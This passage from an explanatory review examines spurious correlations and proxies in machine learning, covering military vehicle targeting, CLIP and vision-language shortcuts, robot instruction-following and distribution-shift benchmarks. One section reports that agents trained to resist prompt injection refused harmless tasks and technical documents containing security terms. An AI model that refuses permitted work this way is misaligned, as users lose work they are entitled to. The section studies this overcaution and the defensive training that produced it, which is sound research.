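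Bruun and Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expect the risk to be greatest when fighters wear no uniforms or when an object's status depends on what people are doing in and around it. They argue that an army may break the law if it relies on overly general target profiles without doing everything feasible to verify the target. Bruun and Bo draw on expert interviews and a workshop, and their examples are hypothetical, so they identify ways a system could fail but do not measure how often it does.

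They think more representative training data would reduce these errors, but collecting it could mean more surveillance of local people. They also want users to have several layers of verification. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself may leave no time for that, so they would limit such weapons to situations that don't require judging human activity.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar position in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. It accepts that software can help commanders gather and analyze information, but says a human must determine whether an object is a military objective. It would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and to places without civilians.

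These restrictions protect civilians better than they protect allies. A T-72 is clearly a military object, so a weapon that attacks T-72s could satisfy the ICRC's restriction on types of target and still destroy a Czech one.

Later statements focus on the human decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that states may come to use probabilities in place of legal assessment, which would gradually weaken the protection of civilians. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, describes AI decision support as fully integrated into current armed conflicts. It argues that these systems change the facts people base their legal judgments on, because they affect what decision-makers can anticipate and compare.

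Even a correct finding that something is a military objective doesn't settle whether to attack it, since the expected harm to civilians may be excessive. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2025) emphasizes that commanders must take precautions to spare civilians before and while they assess that harm. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president again called for a binding international agreement on autonomous and AI-guided weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

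### Four standards for calling a correlation spurious

If the same pneumonia model can be right for an insurer and wrong for a doctor, whether a feature is spurious depends on more than the data. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) examined how researchers make that judgment in 287 papers. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. Most relied on one or more of four other standards.

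| Standard | Papers | A model should use correlations that | Verdict on vehicle origin as a sign of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 | hold in new data | Acceptable in ordinary sectors, spurious if the model must also work in mixed ones |
| Relevance | 104 | are relevant to the task | Acceptable if the task is to judge a vehicle's likely side, doubtful if it is to decide whether to fire |
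| Harmfulness | 80 | cause no social or ethical harm | Unacceptable if it leads to attacks on friendly or neutral vehicles |
| Human-likeness | 53 | a person would use for the same task | Acceptable, since soldiers use it |

Bell and Wang don't discuss the army example, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their standards to it. By the causal definition, vehicle origin would be spurious everywhere, because giving a tank a different turret wouldn't change whose side it was on. But a correlation can be useful without being causal. In Bell and Wang's example, tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so each helps predict the other.

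Bell and Wang find problems with all four standards. No model can generalize to every possible set of data, and researchers rarely specify which sets matter. An army, for example, would have to decide whether its model must work in a coalition sector. Relevance depends on how someone describes the task. Human-likeness assumes that people agree on how to do the task and that their way is worth copying, but at Hohenfels the people made the mistake.

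Of the four, only harmfulness can rule out a correlation that is true, stable and relevant. Bell and Wang's example is software that detects toxic comments. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, but a model that uses this will penalize harmless comments that mention them. In the army log's ordinary sectors, the origin rule is nearly always right, but it misclassifies every vehicle there that isn't hostile. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a vehicle after the model marks it.

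The asthma pattern also passes some of these tests and fails another. It held for new patients under the same care, and asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia, but using the pattern to decide admissions could have killed people. The cost algorithm is harder to judge by any of the four tests, because they assess the link between a feature and a label, and the problem in that case was the label itself.

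### When the right target can't be measured

One objection is that designers use proxies because they can't measure what they want. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health has no single, precise measure. The program's real target was how much each patient would benefit from extra care, which even a perfect measure of health would not have measured. The researchers, like the health systems, assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. In the asthma case, hospitals lacked data on how typical asthmatic patients fare without intensive care. They could have collected it by assigning care at random, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical.

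Some proxy is often unavoidable, as the objection says, but the most convenient one may not be good enough. Obermeyer and colleagues could not observe need directly, but they trained models on three labels and compared which patients each model selected. They also checked the scores against medical tests. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients. These checks are imperfect because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses and test results, so the corrected label may still understate their needs.

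Designers can also work out how much an unmeasured quantity matters. Kusner and Loftus recommend drawing a causal model that includes the unobserved variables, stating the assumptions about them openly, and testing how much the conclusions change under different assumptions, including the worst case. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint their 2020 essay in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

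For a simple version, take the army log with unverified labels and suppose that a fraction *w* of the 500 "hostile" labels in the mixed sector are wrong. The origin rule's true accuracy is then 98.1 − 5*w* percent overall and 100 − 100*w* percent in the mixed sector. As *w* goes from 0 to 0.6, overall accuracy falls only to 95.1%, but accuracy in the mixed sector falls from 100% to 40%. An analyst who doesn't know *w* can trust the overall figure to within a few points but has almost no idea how well the rule works in the mixed sector. If the army can verify only a hundred sightings, it should choose them from the mixed sector.

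Where no good label exists, an army can still change how it uses the model. The model could predict only what an image can establish, such as the type of vehicle and any visible markings, while people with other information judge which side the vehicle belongs to and its legal status. This gives up some of the speed that makes these systems attractive to armies. It also fails if those people assume that any T-72 is an enemy tank.

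That separate judgment would still be necessary with verified labels, because they can go out of date. The ICRC warns that training data can lose its value quickly once a conflict begins, as each side changes its methods to surprise the other.

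## Fourth view: broad training supplies the missing context

On the fourth view, proxies mislead mainly because models learn from narrow data, and a model trained on much of the world's text and images already has most of the context it needs. Such a model could have learned, for example, that an ally may be driving T-72s.

An army's log might contain T-72s from only a handful of sectors. A model trained on the internet has probably been trained on examples of them in museums, at parades and in the armies of several NATO members, so it should be less likely to treat the design as proof of hostility. People can also tell such a model in a sentence, for example, that a Czech unit with T-72s is fighting on the friendly side. Unlike Zuo and Wang's selector, this approach needs no training environments in which the proxy failed, and the sentence can include a movement order that no camera records.

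Broad training can supply the missing context only if the model has the relevant knowledge and uses it. Some models might use it unprompted, and others only when someone states the context. A model can pass a test of one of these abilities and fail a test of another.

### CLIP and the evidence for broad data

The view gained support in 2021 from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and CLIP picks the closest match. This is called *zero-shot* classification because CLIP isn't trained on labeled examples of the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, argues that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit correlations found only in a dataset it never trained on.

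Models trained on ImageNet usually lose accuracy on other sets of images showing the same kinds of objects. OpenAI's announcement of CLIP reports that the model closed up to 75% of this "robustness gap". CLIP also matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled examples.

Later experiments traced the benefit to the data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared models trained on the same photographs with and without captions. The two kinds were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that some CLIP models trained on narrower data were not robust either, and that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a narrower dataset, made it less robust. Learning from language therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and the breadth of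 the data matters.

More recent evidence also favors the view, with exceptions. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. Larger versions did better, and more detailed captions helped. But CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text inside an image.

Some of CLIP's apparent robustness may also come from having seen test images during training. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that CLIP's training data may have overlapped with the test images, and reports that CLIP was not robust to artificial changes.

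### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that the usual tests overstated CLIP's robustness because researchers had designed them around the shortcuts that ImageNet models use. So they built a test, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's own mistakes. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds.

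The result was 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on the backgrounds where the model did best and 5,926 on those where it did worst. For example, the model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

The table shows how this model and some others did.

| Model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points |
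|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP model used to choose the photographs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, medium size (ViT-B/16) | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, larger (ViT-L/14) | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP trained on filtered data (ViT-L/14) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet model, medium size (ViT-B/16) | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models were more robust than CLIP models in this test. The comparison was biased against CLIP, because they had used a CLIP model's errors to decide which photographs counted as hard. The result is still good evidence that CLIP has its own shortcuts, which tests built around ImageNet models had missed.

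More data alone did little to reduce the drop. For the medium-sized network, moving from the 400-million version of a public image collection to the 2-billion version lowered it only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. A much bigger network trained on the larger version lowered it to 10.6 points. Careful filtering of the data also helped.

Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of CLIP, that matching images to captions doesn't prevent shortcuts. If a background takes up enough of the image and nearly always accompanies the same caption, the model learns to associate the two and makes many errors when they no longer go together. They then fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each object usually had its own background color. Even when the captions named the color, CLIP was no more robust than after ordinary fine-tuning.

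Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that reliance on backgrounds can't explain all of CounterAnimal's gap. They used software to isolate the main object before classifying it, which improved accuracy on CounterAnimal and four other tests, so backgrounds and other objects do mislead models. But a vulture in a tree may also be harder to see than one in the sky, which would also help explain why ImageNet models lost between 8 and 20 points.

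*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reduces this problem by placing each of 33 kinds of object on the same set of backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) still uses CounterAnimal's photographs, but in a harsher test. Models learn to distinguish two similar animals from photographs in which each animal appears against only one kind of background, and are then tested on the opposite pairings of animal and background.

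Such tests measure whether a model uses the right feature unprompted. As the last-layer experiments showed, a low score doesn't mean that the feature is missing. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it got only about 42% of spiders on a beach right, which is worse than guessing. The paper nevertheless concludes that CLIP had learned features that could identify the animals but often relied on the background instead.

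### Answers from what an object usually looks like

Newer vision-language models connect an image encoder to a large language model, so they have much more general knowledge than CLIP. That knowledge can itself act as a proxy. Because dogs nearly always have four legs, recognizing a dog is an easier way to answer how many legs it has than counting them.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by showing five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly, but averaged 17.05% accuracy across seven tasks designed to mislead them. When an animal had an extra leg, the models counted its legs correctly 2.1% of the time. About three quarters of all answers matched the usual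 appearance of the object or the surrounding pattern. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later, behaved similarly.

Simple classifiers trained on the output of vision encoders got 95.3% of the leg counts right, so the encoders had captured the extra leg. Poor vision therefore doesn't explain the models' errors. Removing the background from the images more than doubled the models' accuracy, to 38.1%. People under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96% on the test.

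In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used simpler images and newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal image and an altered one in which a familiar part appeared an unusual number of times. They kept most of the numbers small so that counting itself would rarely be difficult. The majority answer among 25 people was correct for 97.5% of the altered images. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on the altered images, the models gave the usual number.

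The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which scored 96.9% on unaltered images and 47.5% on altered ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither is now its developer's strongest model. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, had the best scores on altered images, with 64.6% and 62.1%. Larger models did better than smaller ones in most families. Still, most models were nearly as accurate as people when the usual answer was correct and far less accurate than people when it was wrong.

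Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones. The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the bias toward the usual number seems to come from recognizing the object in the picture.

These results complicate the argument from variety. Broad training teaches a model about exceptions, but it also teaches the typical case, which is much more common. A model that can list the NATO members that operate T-72s may still describe a T-72 in a photograph as Russian. None of these experiments tested that example.

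### Stating the context in words

If a model doesn't use what it knows on its own, someone can tell it that the situation is unusual. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their average by 3.8 points.

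Vo and colleagues had similar results when they asked models to check their answers or to rely only on the image. Worked examples that included five-legged pumas didn't help, and some reasoning models replied that the examples looked wrong.

These instructions warned a model against its expectations in general, without identifying the one that was wrong. A model might more reliably follow a much more specific statement, such as "The T-72s in this sector are Czech." The earlier experiment with altered passages also suggests that a model will usually accept a report on a subject it knows little about, such as today's deployments. But it may strongly associate T-72s with Russia, and it could repeat the report correctly while still relying on that association when it classifies a vehicle.

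A direct test would show a model the same photographs of Czech T-72s with no context, with the name of the exercise, and with an explicit statement of who is driving them. Separate questions would check whether the model can identify which countries operate T-72s. If it answered correctly but called the tanks hostile when given no context, the problem would be that it does not use this information unprompted. If it still called them hostile when told who was driving them, supplying the context would not be enough to correct the error.

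### Sentence patterns in language models

Broadly trained models usually get further training for a particular job, and that training can introduce new shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this by fine-tuning three OLMo-2 language models on facts from Wikipedia. The models had already trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of the parts of speech.

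The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly when they appeared in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern taken from another subject area. The smallest fell from 93% to 42%, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem. In the usual pattern, the largest model was also 93% accurate when key words had been replaced with their opposites, which suggests that its answers depended little on what the sentence meant.

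The models could evidently produce these facts, so the drop looks like a failure to use knowledge, but part of it may come from ambiguity in the sentences. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral wording like "X is associated with Y", so in training the pattern was a useful clue to which fact completed the sentence. Without that clue, some sentences had several reasonable completions.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on existing tasks. GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short texts with 69% accuracy when given reworded versions of familiar prompts and 36% when given prompts from elsewhere. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy was 33% with both. This is weaker evidence because they counted a prompt as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so any model that handles some prompts better than others would tend to show a drop. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama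 4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on these tasks. They did not test reasoning models.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Many robot models also start from a vision-language model, in the hope that its broad training will help the robot understand instructions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether such robots follow instructions. In one simulated experiment, they trained models on two tasks, each shown from its own camera angle. The angle predicted the task perfectly, so a model could ignore the instruction without making errors in training.

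In the test, the robot received the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of these trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the angle instead of the one it was told to do. For π0, a widely used robot model, the rate was 99%.

The remedy, called task scrubbing, adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the model's visual features. Training improves the classifier while changing the visual features to make the task harder to identify. The visual clue to the task therefore keeps shifting, and the instruction becomes more reliable than the clue. The table gives averages over three training runs before and after the remedy.

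| Robot model | Shortcut rate | Success when angle and instruction conflict | Success when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |

The average for π0.5 combines two training runs in which the remedy worked with a third in which the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. The remedy also made π0.5 worse at tasks it could already do. A low shortcut rate doesn't guarantee success, because a robot can attempt the right task and fail, as SmolVLA usually did before the remedy.

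Gerigk and colleagues then trained real robots to move a cup to the left or right. When the cup's color and the background both indicated the side, one version of SmolVLA always followed those cues instead of the instruction. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction every time. That result comes from one training run per condition.

This is the clearest evidence that stating the context may not be enough. The robots received a correct and specific instruction, but their training had not required them to use it. The same could happen to a drone model fine-tuned on sightings in which the sector report always agreed with the vehicle's design. The model could learn to classify those sightings without using the report, and might still not use it when a partner nation's T-72s arrived.

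Earlier training on varied robot tasks did make the models more responsive to language at the start of fine-tuning. But general ability was a poor predictor of shortcut use. Among the vision-language models that Gerigk and colleagues built into robots, the one with the best average benchmark score produced a robot with a high shortcut rate.

Scrubbing trains a model away from a proxy, so broad training also needed the first view's method here. Scrubbing also has the familiar limitation that the researchers had to know which cue might mislead the robot, because they chose its strength for each model partly by looking at trials where the cue and the instruction conflicted.

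### Training agents to resist malicious instructions

Even training meant to make a model safer can teach it surface cues. Language-model agents carry out tasks with software tools, and some developers fine-tune them to ignore malicious instructions in the material they read. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 ordinary tasks to small Llama and Mistral models with and without such training. One method reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 63.9% for a Llama model and from 50.5% to 1.0% for a Mistral model.

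Li and Zhao attribute the damage to shortcut learning. The best evidence is that the trained models often refused harmless technical documents containing security terms, as if the vocabulary were a sign of an attack. Many of the other failures happened at the first step, before an agent had read any outside material, so they are better evidence of general damage than of a response to particular words. A Llama model that Meta had trained with its own version of the method completed 85.6% of the tasks, so defensive training doesn't have to do this much damage.

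## What the spurious-correlation benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence on how to handle a misleading proxy comes from a few public datasets. In most of them, a feature such as the background predicts the label in nearly all the training data, and the test measures how the model performs when it doesn't. Whether success on these datasets would carry over to a T-72 in a coalition sector depends on what changes between training and test.

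### How the main tests are built

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

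| Group | Training images | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%, but misclassifies every image in the two small groups. An ordinarily trained network was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on the worst group. If that group is the waterbirds on land, misclassifying 40% of them lowers average accuracy by less than half a point.

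Sagawa and colleagues calculated that average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Their test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background, so the background rule would score only 50% on it. They also balanced the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the length of training. They warn that choosing these settings would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

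In CelebA, the correlation between hair color and gender was already in the photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

Colored MNIST is the set of red and green digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used to test invariant risk minimization. It is harsher than the other two because color usually indicates the correct label in training but does so only 10% of the time in the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding an environment where color had its usual meaning left a large gap between the worst environment and the typical one, while adding one where that meaning was reversed made the gap much smaller. Much of the difficulty therefore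 comes from the absence of any reversed example in training.

WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets, uses naturally occurring differences between training and test data. Its datasets include satellite images from different continents and wildlife photographs from different cameras. On the satellite images, one model identified land use with 55.7% accuracy in the Americas but only 32.3% in Africa. Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, tests whether a model can detect breast cancer metastases in microscope images of tissue from a hospital that contributed no training images. Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, so the images can have a pink cast at one hospital and a purple cast at another.

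### DomainBed and ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for *domain generalization*, training on data from several sources, or domains, to predict well in a new one. But they had tested these methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods under the same rules, including ordinary training, group DRO and invariant risk minimization. Their testbed, DomainBed, had seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

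Ordinary training, run carefully, did as well as the specialized methods and beat the best published averages on four of the datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with a previous best of 84.5%. The comparison with published results is somewhat unfair because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier papers, but in their own runs they gave every method the same advantages.

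Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also objected to how researchers chose settings, and argued that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings without the test domain. Without data from the new domain, nobody can check directly which settings work best there. Many papers didn't explain how the settings were chosen, and some researchers might have used the test data.

The finding has held up fairly well. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later published covered 14 methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on datasets with uneven subgroups. They found that existing methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others, and that improving worst-group accuracy could worsen other important measures. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) still found no clear evidence that specialized methods beat ordinary training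 across the standard benchmarks.

One explanation is that specialized methods had little to correct in these benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in six of their seven datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to an image, so a sketch of a dog is still labeled "dog". The link between image and label changes only in Colored MNIST.

### When benchmarks disagree

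Spurious-correlation benchmarks often rank methods differently, which makes it hard to use them to choose a method for a new dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in settings such as grass or dim light. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

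Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must do noticeably worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model the ordinary way and another with more weight on examples from small groups. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

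K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ].

A high K means the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. Counting how often the feature and the label coincide wouldn't measure this, because a model can't exploit a feature it can't detect. Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the correlation or obscured the birds, and fell when they obscured the backgrounds.

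The table gives results for some of the benchmarks, with spreads as standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so a value near zero is a bad sign.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
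| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which uses ImageNet photographs with informative backgrounds, met none of the requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants failed only the last one. Bell and colleagues had built Animals vs. Plants as a control, with a correlated feature (the region where the photograph was taken) that a model could hardly detect, so its failure is reassuring. MultiNLI's failure matters more, because researchers have often used it to compare methods for removing spurious features, although its creators designed it to test language understanding. Bell and colleagues also think researchers should stop using CelebA on ethical grounds, because its gender labels are binary judgments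 by annotators.

They advise engineers to calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best on it. In their test, this did at least as well on five of eight datasets as picking the method with the highest average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones. The gains were small, though. Averaging their results over the eight datasets gives a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% for the closest benchmark, 71.5% for all benchmarks and 72.3% for the valid ones, so discarding invalid benchmarks helped slightly more than finding the most similar one.

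Calculating K also requires group labels, and K can't show whether the input contains a better feature. In the invented army log, the only input is "Soviet pattern". For a vehicle that isn't hostile, an ordinary model gives the correct label a probability of 0.049, while a reweighted model gives it 0.5. Calculated per vehicle with natural logarithms, K is log(0.5/0.049) = 2.3, which is closest to the K for CelebA. Last-layer retraining was the best method on CelebA, but on this log it can only give every vehicle a 0.5 probability of being hostile.

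### Accuracy on the line

A more basic doubt is whether the tests penalize spurious features at all. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, across many kinds of model, accuracy in training conditions closely predicted accuracy in new ones. The two accuracies lie near a line when plotted against each other, so the pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. The link was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17.

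Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that researchers should be suspicious of a benchmark when the models that are more accurate in training also do better in the test. If models gain accuracy in training by using a feature that misleads elsewhere, the most accurate ones should do worse in the test. If they do better, using every available correlation was a good strategy, and the benchmark can't distinguish a robust model from one that relies on correlations that still hold in the test.

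In Li's two-feature example, if the shortcut stays reliable in the test, a model that relies on it beats one that ignores it, but the shortcut model fails badly if the shortcut reverses. A benchmark in which the shortcut stays reliable would therefore rank the shortcut model higher, even though its designers meant to penalize shortcuts.

Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According to their paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shift can meet these conditions if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much noisier in the test data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reaches a compatible result for linear classifiers, showing that the pattern can break when a model gives weight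 to irrelevant features, the shift pushes those features against the weights, and the model classifies examples by only a small margin.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an audit of leading datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most still showed "accuracy on the line," meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original data distribution also had higher accuracy on the shifted one. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, contrasts these benchmarks with a medical case in which a model learned to recognize collapsed lungs by the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

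Accuracy on the line could also mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, in which case the benchmarks are realistic. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge this reading in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched within the test sets and found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions had lower accuracy. Such a search could find some subsets by chance, but these were also coherent in content, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The harmful shifts may therefore be present in existing benchmarks but hidden by the average, as the mixed sector is hidden in the army log.

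### Too few exceptions to choose a method

Even a benchmark with a harmful shift can make correction look easier than it is. Waterbirds has a balanced validation set, but a hospital or an army would usually have to choose a method's settings using data as skewed as its training data. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested methods under that constraint in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version of each dataset, the misleading feature matched the label in 98% of the images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each of the two groups where it didn't match.

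The table shows how networks trained from random weights performed before any correction. The first four rows use the 98% version. Follicles is a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size naturally correlates with stage of growth.

| Dataset and misleading feature | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, averaged over groups | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, brightness of background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
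| CelebA smiles, watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Camelyon17, color cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| CelebA blond hair, gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Follicles, size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The network for Camelyon17 scored nearly perfectly in validation but did little better than guessing on the balanced test. Relying on gender lowered accuracy less than relying on a watermark or a color cast, probably because gender is harder to recognize.

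Delzer and Bender then compared five corrections. Last-layer retraining brought only moderate gains. Counterfactual knowledge distillation did best, with the highest average group accuracy in six of nine tests. This method alters each image until the model changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set as a new exception.

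This ranking calls for some caution. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the winning method drew on knowledge that the others lacked. Bender had also helped develop that method. Last-layer retraining usually had only 32 images, all from the original training set, although its designers recommend new ones. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably made it less effective.

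Their finding about model selection applies more generally. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time on that group has a 25% chance of a perfect score, and one that is right only 10% of the time has a 19% chance of getting at least one image right. An engineer comparing dozens of settings this way will often pick one that scored well by luck. The published results on Waterbirds avoid this problem because Sagawa and colleagues could paste together as many images of rare combinations as they needed.

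### When the label itself changes

In nearly all of these datasets, the correct label for an image stays the same wherever someone uses the model. A duck is a waterbird on a lake or in a forest, and cancerous tissue is cancerous at every hospital. But the label coincides with a particular background or color cast more often in some settings than in others. For a model that takes the whole image as input, this is mostly covariate shift, whereas the Czech T-72s were an example of concept shift.

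Colored MNIST does have a real concept shift, though its source is artificial. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit alone doesn't determine the label. In the training environment where color matches the label 90% of the time, 96% of images whose digit and color both indicate "high" are labeled "high". In the test environment, only 25% of such images are. The changing label doesn't correspond to anything outside the dataset, unlike a tank's label, which records the army it belongs to.

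The best evidence on how often the link between input and label changes in real data comes from work on tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. Their testbed, WhyShift, has 169 pairs of training and target populations, and in 80% of them the shift was mainly concept shift, a change in the link between input and label. Some of the data come from the US census, in which people with the same recorded characteristics can have different outcomes in different states.

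Liu and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, so their findings may not apply when the relationship between features and labels changes. One such finding, known as "accuracy on the line", is that a model's performance on the training population predicts its performance on the target population. In WhyShift, this held only when covariate shift dominated.

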